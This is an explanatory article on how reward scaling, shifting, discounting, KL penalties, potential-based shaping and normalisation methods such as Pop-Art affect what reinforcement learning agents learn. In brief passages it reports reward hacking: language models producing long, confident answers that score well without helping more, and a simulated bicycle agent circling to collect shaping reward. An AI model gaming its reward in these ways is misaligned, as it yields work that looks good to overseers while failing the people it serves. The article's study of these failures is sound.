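# Reward scale and normalisation in reinforcement learning, and how they set trade-offs between objectives

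## What are reward, value and a weighted objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system to make decisions by scoring what it does, without showing it the right move. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that later scores tend to be higher. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots this way.

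The *agent* is the system that makes the choices. At each step it is in some situation, called its *state*, picks an action, and receives a single number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 at every step when the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. An untrained thermostat turns the heater on and off at random, so the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it settles on a policy like "on when cold, off when warm".

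That reward leaves out heating bills and wear on the boiler, and a thermostat that held the room at 71.9°F would receive exactly as much as one that held it at 70°F. Training uses only the reward, so a designer who cares about the bill has to include it in the reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is always possible. His "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one such signal. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, replies that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". He also describes a practical problem called reward hacking, in which the designer gets the reward wrong and an agent that maximises it perfectly may do something the designer never wanted.

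### From rewards to values

Rewards arrive step after step, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The usual total is the discounted *return*:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 after 15 steps gets a return of 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. If it takes 17 steps to reach the same reward, it gets about 0.84.

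Discounting favours getting things done sooner, and it keeps the total reward finite when a task never ends, provided γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops at the next step, which partly explains why later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting. Lambert explains that γ = 1 is the usual setting for language models because one score typically covers a whole response and the training treats all the words in it as parts of a single action.

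A return describes one run. Runs differ, because policies can be random and so can the world. The *value* of a situation is the expected return from there on, the average over all the ways things might go:

V(s) = E[Gₜ], starting from situation s and following a given policy.

A state's value depends on the policy. The same cold room has a high value under the sensible thermostat rule and a low one under random flipping. Value is also an average over possible runs, so an agent that reaches Murphy's goal in 15 steps half the time, and never reaches it otherwise, starts from a value of about 0.43, even though no single run gives that return.

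### How the numbers change the agent

The algorithms that made reinforcement learning popular for language models belong to a family called *policy gradients*. The policy is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that turns a situation into a probability for each possible action. Training goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts, for instance by writing a response to a prompt.
2. A program, or another network, scores the result.
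3. The algorithm works out which way to move each adjustable number so as to make that same action more probable.
4. It moves them that way if the action was good and the opposite way if it was bad, and it moves them further the better or worse the action was.

Whether a response counts as good depends on what it is compared with. Suppose one response to a prompt scores 11 and another scores 10. An algorithm that used the raw scores would push up the probability of both, the first slightly harder, and would need many samples to distinguish the difference between them from noise. So the algorithm first subtracts a baseline, such as the average of 10.5. The result is called the *advantage*, which is +0.5 for the first response and −0.5 for the second. A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing. Lambert shows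 that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the situation, and not on the action, doesn't change the average update and can reduce noise.

The size of the advantage matters as well as its sign. An example with an advantage of 2 has four times as much weight in the policy update as one with an advantage of 0.5, although some algorithms then cap how far a batch of examples can move the policy. Scaling advantages up or down therefore changes how much the agent learns from each example.

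Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the value. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek and popular for training models to reason, has no second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts that average from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. If two of four answers to a maths problem are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

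### Rewards learned from people

A program can check the answer to a maths problem and assign a reward of 1 or 0, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether a reply was tactful. To reward qualities like tact, developers train a *reward model*, a network that assigns rewards in place of a human judge. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred responses tend to score higher.

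The standard recipe assumes a particular link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Scores of 2 and 1 predict that the judge picks the first response about 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary: a score of 5 means nothing until one knows what other responses to the prompt score. (The size of a gap does mean something. A gap of 2 predicts 88%.)

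A reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and a learner that pushes hard enough on a stand-in will find where it goes wrong. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident-sounding answers which scored well and helped no more than before. The common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the trained policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The agent then maximises

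expected reward − β × KL(trained policy, reference policy).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they match. If a model can give only two replies, and training moves their probabilities from 50% each under the reference policy to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.019, so the shift improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than that. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Many developers of reasoning models, whose rewards come from checkable answers, now switch the penalty off.

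β is already a trade-off between two things in different units, reward on one side and drift on the other, and somebody has to pick it.

### Several objectives at once

Most designers want more than one thing. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want power, enough water for the farms downstream, and no floods. Each of these is an *objective*, and each can have its own reward component.

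If the reward components are kept separate, a policy has a list of values, one per objective, and two such lists can't always be ranked. If one policy generates more power and another floods less often, neither is better until somebody decides how much power to give up to avoid a flood. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, call the rule that turns the list into one number a scalarisation function. The simplest and most common is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results.

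r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Returns are sums of rewards and values are averages of returns, so the value of any policy under the weighted reward is w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The agent still receives a single reward, so all the definitions above apply unchanged. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) observes that one can always recast a weighted sum as a task with one reward function, and that in theory it therefore has no advantage over such a task.

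A pair of weights fixes an *exchange rate* between two objectives. With weights w₁ and w₂, a gain of w₂/w₁ units of the first objective exactly offsets the loss of one unit of the second. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a city's transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Both objectives can be converted to money, because economists put a price on lost working time and pollution credits trade on an open market. Suppose an hour of commuters' time costs €20 and a tonne of pollution €60 (these prices are invented). Cutting pollution by one tonne then offsets three hours of delay. If the price of credits rises to €120 per tonne, it offsets six hours, and the best plan may change.

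Hours and tonnes are real units, and a market supplies one of the prices, but designers of reward functions rarely have either to work with. According to Hayes and colleagues, the reservoir's engineers would set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for power at each step and a penalty for each step of unmet irrigation demand. They would then train the agent and change the numbers if they didn't like what it did. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind", because the engineers try only a few of very many combinations and stop at the first acceptable one, which may be far from the best available. The engineers also have to guess the preferences of someone else, such as a government.

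*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the usual interpretation of weights, which is that a larger weight makes an objective more important and should increase its influence on the policy. But Hayes and colleagues warn that a designer who wants to double average power output can't expect to get it by doubling the weight on power, because outcomes need not change in proportion to weights. The *nominal weight* is the one the designer writes down, and the *effective weight* is the influence the component actually has on what the agent learns or chooses.

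One reason for the two to differ is that components come in different sizes. Power output might be hundreds of megawatt-hours a day, while the number of floods is one or two. Engineers therefore use *normalisation*, which rescales numbers to a standard range or spread. One common form rescales them to between 0 and 1, typically by subtracting the smallest and dividing by the difference between the largest and smallest. The other, which Lambert calls whitening, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that the results have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Rewards of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.5 and 1 under the first and about −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under the second. Both are *positive affine transformations*, which multiply by a positive constant and add a constant. Engineers normalise rewards, returns, values or advantages, often just to keep training stable, but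 this isn't always harmless.

### The warehouse robot

For example, a robot might carry goods around a warehouse where people also work. Its designer has two objectives, delivery and safety, and scores each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The robot can follow one of three policies.

| Policy | Delivery | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.995 |
| Slow | 0.20 | 1.00 |

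The designer considers delivery and safety equally important, and so gives both scores equal weight.

This table leads to three questions. How were the numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, when rewards add up over many steps and their total can be almost any size? After scaling, does a safety score of 0.97 still measure what the designer meant by safety? And when safety and delivery have equal weights, what determines how much delivery the robot gives up for a little more safety?

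## When does rescaling or shifting rewards change the best behaviour?

Rescaling rewards to between 0 and 1 is a positive affine transformation. In a task that never ends, with a single reward and an agent that finds the best policy exactly, such a transformation makes no difference to what the agent does. The proof takes a few lines. Replace every reward r by cr + b, where c is positive. The return becomes

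G′ = (cr₀ + b) + γ(cr₁ + b) + γ²(cr₂ + b) + …

G′ = c(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …)

G′ = cG + b/(1 − γ),

because 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1. Values are averages of returns, so every value V turns into cV + b/(1 − γ). The added term is the same for every policy, and multiplying by a positive number never reverses an inequality. A policy that was better than another is therefore still better.

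Suppose a designer changes the thermostat's rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −10. With γ = 0.99, a perfect policy had a value of 100 and now has a value of 0. A policy that had a value of 50 now has −500. The numbers look very different, but the ranking is the same. (A negative c would reverse it, and the best policy would become the worst.)

The proof depends on conditions that are easy to miss. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) state them in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, where they prove a version of the result for a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The task must go on forever, so reaching a time limit doesn't count as an ending. The network that estimates values must be able to represent the rescaled values as well as the original ones, and no state may have a fixed value.

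That last condition matters most in practice. Programs normally assign a value of zero to whatever comes after the end of a task, and this zero stays fixed when all the other values shift. At γ = 0.995, the setting Park and colleagues mostly use, adding 1 to each reward raises every other value by 200. A fixed zero can also arise by accident. In one version of their method, if the recorded data contain transitions into a state but none out of it, that state also has a value of zero, so it acts as an ending even if the task hasn't ended.

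### Episodes of different lengths

Many tasks end, such as when a game finishes or a robot reaches its destination. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. If an episode lasts T steps, adding b to every reward adds b(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) to the return. That amount depends on T, which often depends on what the agent does.

Suppose an agent can leave now for a reward of 5, or stay for ten steps at 0.4 each, after which the episode ends. Without discounting, leaving gives 5 and staying gives 4, so the agent should leave. If we add 0.2 to every reward, leaving gives 5.2 because it takes one step, and staying gives 6 because it takes ten, so the agent should stay. In general, adding a bonus b to every reward makes staying better when 4 + 10b exceeds 5 + b, which happens when b is greater than 1/9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the original rewards by ten would not change the choice, since leaving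 would give 50 and staying would give 40.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, describe how shifting every reward by a large enough constant changes the best policy. The best policy is to end the episode as quickly as possible if the constant is subtracted, and to prolong it as long as possible if the constant is added.

Routine normalisation can cause a milder version of this. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step except the one that takes it out, which gets 0. Without discounting, the best policy is the fastest way out. Rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 gives 0 for every ordinary step and 1 for the exit step. Every policy that eventually finds the exit then has a return of 1, however long it takes. Whitening the rewards carries the same risk, because it subtracts their mean.

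### Death as zero reward

One version of this result concerns AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general-purpose learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has seen so far, which no real computer could do. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent which maximises value then behaves exactly as if death were a state it can never leave, with a reward of zero at every step. Nobody has to choose that zero, because the sum of rewards leaves out everything after death.

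They then consider AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start, and prove two theorems about it:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, AIμ won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, AIμ will take such an action whenever there is one.

Death has a value of 0, and Martin and colleagues assume in their proofs that at least one available action has a different value. When no reward is negative, that action must be worth more than 0, so it is better than dying. When every reward is negative, every way of surviving is worth less than 0, so dying is the best option. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 moves them to between −1 and 0, which turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

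These theorems cover certain death and do not directly address an agent that weighs a small risk of dying against other things. They also assume that the reward for death stays at zero when the other rewards are shifted. If a designer instead modelled death as an explicit state with its own reward, and shifted that reward along with the rest, the ranking of behaviours would not change, just as it does not in any task that never ends.

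It also matters whether the agent knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it only observes histories in which it has survived. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the risk of death along the path it follows therefore falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. It can still believe that something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

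The authors tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that a system that became capable of destroying itself would do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The suggestion also depends on an idealised agent that maximises value exactly.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) illustrates the same effect more simply. A player should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. If the player can't leave, subtracting a dollar from every payout doesn't change the best way to play. The same is true for AIμ in the paper's setup, because it can't end the interaction.

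They also study what happens when every reward changes sign. For any agent, they define a mirror image that responds to each punishment as the original would respond to a reward of the same size, and vice versa. In an environment with all reward signs reversed, the mirror image earns exactly the negative of what the original agent earned in the original environment. So it is only a convention that rewards are positive and punishments negative, provided one flips both the agent and the environment. Changing the signs leaves zero where it was, but subtracting 1 from every reward moves the rewards relative to zero, which matters when something else in the problem, such as death, has a value fixed at zero.

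### Additions that are safe

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything, so designers often add extra rewards along the way. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point and collected the reward on each lap.

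The slides present a paper of the same name, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), which traces such bugs to one cause and shows how to avoid them. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that moves towards the goal gains potential, and one that moves away pays it back. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are

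[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γᵀ goes to zero, and in one that does, the designer sets the potential to zero at every ending. Either way, the extra rewards add −Φ(s₀) to the return, which depends only on where the agent started. As Klassen points out, this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

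Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, no other kind of added reward is safe, because it will change the best policy in some environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this result holds only up to positive affine transformation.

A constant bonus is a special case of shaping if the bonus on the final step is corrected. De Asis and colleagues show this by giving terminal states a potential of zero and every other state the same potential. To add b to each ordinary step, that potential has to be −b/(1 − γ), and the final step then gets b/(1 − γ) instead of b. In the example of leaving or staying, with b = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the final step gets a bonus of 20, which is the discounted total the agent would have received by collecting 0.2 for ever.

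| Rewards, with γ = 0.99 | Leave now | Stay ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 added to every step | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 added, with the final step corrected | 25.0 | 23.8 |

The correction adds 20 to both options, so leaving is the better choice again. Without discounting, the correction would be infinite, and any constant bonus per step can change the best behaviour. For that case, De Asis and colleagues give a version that shifts only the last reward.

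Extending the idea can easily break the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that researchers in 2015 found a way to turn any added reward into a potential by letting the potential depend on the action and time as well as the state. Another group showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy.

### A second term in the objective

So far the agent has maximised only its expected return. Developers who train language models with a KL penalty add a second term to this objective, and rescaling or shifting the rewards does not change that term.

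For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and ref(y) for the probability under the reference policy. The agent maximises

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/ref(y)].

To find the best policy, start with a guess:

π*(y) = ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/ref(y)] + β ln Z. Put that into J, and the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

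J = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies match. So J is largest when π = π*, which confirms the guess that the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β).

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt still doesn't change the best behaviour, because Z cancels it. Multiplying every reward by a constant can change it. For example, doubling every reward doubles r/β, just as halving β would.

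For example, suppose β = 1 and two responses are equally likely under the reference policy. If the better one scores 1 point more, the best policy gives it with odds of e to 1, or 73% of the time. If the rewards double, the odds become e² to 1 and the share rises to 88%. If the original rewards are multiplied by ten, the share is above 99.99%. Scaling the rewards this way changes how often the best policy gives the better response, but not which response is better. These shares also depend on the reference policy. If it gave the better response only 1% of the time, the first two would be 2.7% and 6.9%.

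In physics, the probability that a system is in a given state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature), and β corresponds to the temperature here. Scaling up rewards is like cooling the system, which concentrates probability on its best state. This is why researchers call the reward scale an *inverse temperature*.

Normalising rewards changes this temperature unless the developer adjusts β to match. Suppose the scores from a reward model have a standard deviation of 0.5. Whitening divides them by 0.5, so the gap between any two responses' scores doubles. To get the same policy as before, the developer has to double β too.

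An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many actions, works in the same way. Entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from a policy that picks every action equally often, so the derivation above carries over with that policy as the reference. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave the best policy under an entropy bonus unchanged: potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping that action's average reward the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is not one of them, although it does preserve how an agent ranks gambles over whole runs by expected return.

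Park and colleagues deal with another common second term. An agent that learns from recorded data usually has one term that favours actions with high values and another that favours imitating the data. An action's value is the expected return after taking it. A popular way to balance the two terms is to divide the first by the average absolute action value. This cancels the effect of multiplying the rewards by a constant, but not the effect of shifting them. If the action values are all positive and average 10, a shift that adds 20 to each triples the divisor, so the first term has a third of its former weight. The imitation term doesn't change, so the agent imitates more.

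Their remedy is to divide by the average absolute advantage. An advantage is the difference between two values, so b/(1 − γ) cancels. Across ten test tasks, with the same value estimates, this raised the average success rate from 29.5% to 49.3% when each method used its best single imitation weight. The invariance is useful only in tasks that never end. In a task with true endings, shifting the rewards changes what the designer has asked for, and Park and colleagues note that training shouldn't ignore that change.

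### Learners that only approximate the best policy

An agent can learn different behaviour from two sets of rewards that have the same best policy, because training takes finite steps and stops before it is perfect. In the simplest kind of training, each network parameter changes by the learning rate times a gradient. In a policy gradient method, doubling the rewards doubles the advantages and so the size of every step, just as doubling the learning rate would. Training becomes unstable if the steps are too large and slow if they are too small.

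Rewards in practice differ by far more than a factor of two. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 57 Atari games and recorded the average loss, which measures how wrong the agent's value estimates are. The loss was below 0.01 in a handful of games and above 10,000 in another handful.

The optimiser Adam gives some protection against changes in reward scale. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient becomes ten times as large, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold, so the step stays almost the same. But this works only for a constant factor that applies to everything. When an agent discovers a much larger reward halfway through training, the running averages take time to adjust. Many training programs also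 have fixed thresholds, such as a cap on gradient size, and larger rewards cross them more often. Adam also rescales the sum of all the gradients, so if the rewards grow and an entropy bonus doesn't, the bonus still loses influence. This changes which policy is best, and an optimiser can't correct for that.

Adam does little about constants added to the rewards. Schaul and colleagues point out that in a task with an ending, the value network must then predict how much longer the episode will last, which can become the dominant part of what it has to learn. In a task that never ends, the constant doesn't change the best behaviour but still makes learning harder. With an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, every value contains a constant of about 100, which the network has to learn before it can estimate the much smaller differences between actions. De Asis and colleagues remove this constant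 by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, with the correction for endings described above, and find that agents can then learn from less experience. The scaling method of Schaul and colleagues, which divides the agent's errors by a typical size, is meant to work alongside Adam.

Potential-based shaping also changes how an agent learns, which is why people use it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard algorithms, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Shaping therefore acts as an initial guess at the values, and it helps to the extent that the guess is good.

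Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with PPO agents in small grid worlds. The agents could see only nearby squares, and only the reward differed between conditions. In one world, a line of lava with a single gap lay between the start and the goal. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning compared with no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit, and more than twice as many episodes ended in the lava early in training.

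The rule about endings helps to explain these deaths. Potentials based on distance to the goal are negative on every ordinary square, but lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be zero. An agent that steps into lava therefore collects a bonus for moving from a negative potential to zero. Halfway along the route, that bonus is about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so a perfect agent would never choose the lava, but an agent at the start of training hasn't learned that yet.

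Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that broke the rules by rewarding progress without penalising retreat. None of the 20 agents trained on it learned the task. By their calculation, an agent could move back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever and collect a discounted total of about 2, roughly what it would get for reaching the goal.

In a world with a wall in place of the lava, some agents with the smaller field of view and the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. This failure remains unexplained. The formula gives an agent a tiny bonus for standing still when its potential is negative, which seemed the likely cause, but some agents got stuck even after the experimenters shifted the potential to penalise standing still.

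## How are discounted values brought into a bounded range?

A return adds up many rewards, so it can exceed 1 even when every reward is rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step for ever gives the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Multiplying returns by 1 − γ therefore puts them between 0 and 1. Because 1 − γ is a positive constant, this doesn't change which policy is best if the objective has no other term, such as a KL penalty.

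### Averages instead of sums

After the multiplication, the return from step t is

(1 − γ)rₜ + (1 − γ)γrₜ₊₁ + (1 − γ)γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The weights on the rewards add up to 1, so the normalised value is a weighted average that lies between the smallest and largest reward. It is also easier to interpret than a sum. If the thermostat has a normalised value of 0.8, the room is near its target temperature 80% of the time, with earlier steps counting for more.

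The first n weights add up to

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − γⁿ.

At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the weight, the next 100 carry 23%, and the rest carry 13%. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures how far ahead an agent looks by its *effective horizon*, the number of steps after which half the weight is left. This is 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and between 13 and 14 at γ = 0.95.

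Rewards that lie between other limits a and b also need rescaling, which replaces r with (r − a)/(b − a). Hutter notes that the same formula converts the normalised value. For example, if rewards run from −10 to 0, a weighted average of −2 becomes 0.8.

A learner can also work with normalised values from the start. An ordinary value is the expected reward plus γ times the value of the next state. For normalised values the relation is

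V(s) = (1 − γ)r + γV(s′),

averaged over what may happen next. The right-hand side is itself a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so the target for learning never leaves that range.

However, many tasks use only a tiny part of the range. In the earlier example with a single reward of 1 after 15 steps, the return of 0.86 becomes 0.0086. At this discount factor, a task whose only reward is a single 1 can't have a normalised value above 0.01. Schaul and colleagues therefore list dividing by the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), among the tempting simple fixes that fail. The largest possible error in a value estimate grows with the horizon, but the typical error is often much smaller.

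### Discounts that are not powers of γ

The same method works for any sequence of discounts with a finite sum. Write dₖ for the weight of the reward at step k, and Dₖ for the sum of all the weights from step k onwards. The normalised value at step k is then the expected value of

(dₖrₖ + dₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + dₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …)/Dₖ.

Hutter introduced this definition in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Theorists who study general-purpose agents such as AIXI still use it, for instance in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). If dₖ = γᵏ, then Dₖ = γᵏ/(1 − γ), and the definition reduces to the formula above.

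With other sequences, the weight on the immediate reward can change as the agent ages. If dₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)), the remaining sum is Dₖ = 1/k, so the immediate reward carries half the weight at step 1 and only 1/101 at step 100. The effective horizon equals the agent's age, so an agent that has lived for 100 steps looks about 100 steps ahead. Hutter likes this choice because nobody has to pick a time scale in advance. He adds that people of age k seem to plan for about the next k years at most.

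Here the normaliser changes at every step, but this doesn't change the agent's plans. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that multiplying all the discounts by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. It also proves that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if the discounts it uses at one age are proportional to those it uses at any other age. Dividing by Dₖ preserves this proportionality.

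A moving window can make an agent keep changing its plan. Suppose that at every step an agent gives equal weight to the current reward and the next one, and ignores the rest. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does half their sum, which is the agent's normalised value. Lattimore and Hutter put such an agent in an environment where it can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 now to 2/3 at the next step and 3/4 at the one after. The best plan within the window is to wait one step and collect 2/3. One step later, the best plan is to wait again and collect 3/4. The agent keeps waiting and never collects anything. An agent with geometric discounting, γᵏ, eventually collects.

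### Bounding each reward or bounding the total

The methods so far limit each reward, and the normaliser turns this into a limit on the return. The alternative is to limit the total reward directly. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines an agent's intelligence by its performance across all computable environments, which requires a common scale. They first consider geometrically discounted rewards, divided by the sum of the discounts. But a fixed γ sets a horizon that is too short for some tasks, and leaving γ free would give a different definition of intelligence for each value. They therefore admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

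*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that geometric discounting keeps the total reward finite but also makes earlier rewards count for more than later ones. Capping the total instead keeps it finite without a discount factor, so each environment's rewards can determine how much early and late successes are worth.

The two conventions give occasional rewards very different weights. In an undiscounted task of 1,000 steps, if each reward may be as large as 1, the total has to be divided by 1,000, so reaching a goal once contributes at most 0.001. If only the total is limited, reaching the goal can be worth 1. A task that gives the same reward at every step also meets this limit if that reward is at most 0.001.

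*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns the definition into a practical test, points out that a tester cannot know whether a given program will respect a cap on total reward. If each reward is limited and discounted geometrically instead, the tester can calculate at any step how much reward could still come, and stop when the remainder is negligible. After 500 steps at γ = 0.99, less than 0.7% of the maximum remains. But discounting gives the least weight to late steps, when the agent has learned the most, so the test uses trials of fixed length with a limit on each reward and no discounting.

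### When nobody knows the range

All of this requires knowing the limits in advance. But programmers often train one algorithm on many tasks whose rewards differ enormously. Atari games became the standard test for this problem. Their highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*. The range a learner meets also shifts during training, as it improves and discovers new rewards.

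These differences affect how a value network learns. The network predicts a value for the current state, and training compares this prediction with a *target*, the reward just received plus γ times the network's prediction for the next state. The gap between the two is the error, and larger errors produce larger changes to the network. A learning rate that suits one game can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

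The first well-known solution was crude. DQN, an agent that DeepMind described in 2015, learned to play many Atari games with a single set of training settings. It used *reward clipping*, which cuts every reward off at −1 and 1:

r′ = max(−1, min(1, r)).

DQN clipped the errors in the same way. Clipping rewards is not an affine transformation, and it can change the task. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain that the agent then maximises how often it receives rewards, regardless of their size. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet and eating a ghost worth up to 1,600 points both give a reward of 1. Collecting as many rewards as possible works well in many Atari games, so agents with clipped rewards often score well. But Schaul and colleagues note that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve.

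### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping and still use one learning rate for all games. Their method, *Pop-Art*, rescales the targets to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and keeps updating the scale during training. The network's last layer multiplies the features h of a state by weights w and adds a number b. Its output, g = wh + b, is a normalised value, and the actual value is σg + μ. Each update has four steps:

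1. Compute the target Y in the original units.
2. Update two running averages, one of the targets and one of their squares: μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY and ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY². The new standard deviation σ is the square root of ν − μ².
3. Correct the last layer so that every actual value stays the same: w ← (σ_old/σ_new)w and b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new.
4. Compare g with the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, and adjust the network to reduce the difference.

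The third step distinguishes Pop-Art from ordinary normalisation. Suppose μ = 10 and σ = 5, and the network outputs 0.4 for some state, so its unnormalised value is 12. Then a few large targets move the statistics to μ = 20 and σ = 10. If the output stayed at 0.4, the state's value would jump to 24, although the agent has learned nothing new about it. The same would happen to every other state. The third step keeps the value at 12 by changing the output to −0.8, since 10 × (−0.8) + 20 = 12.

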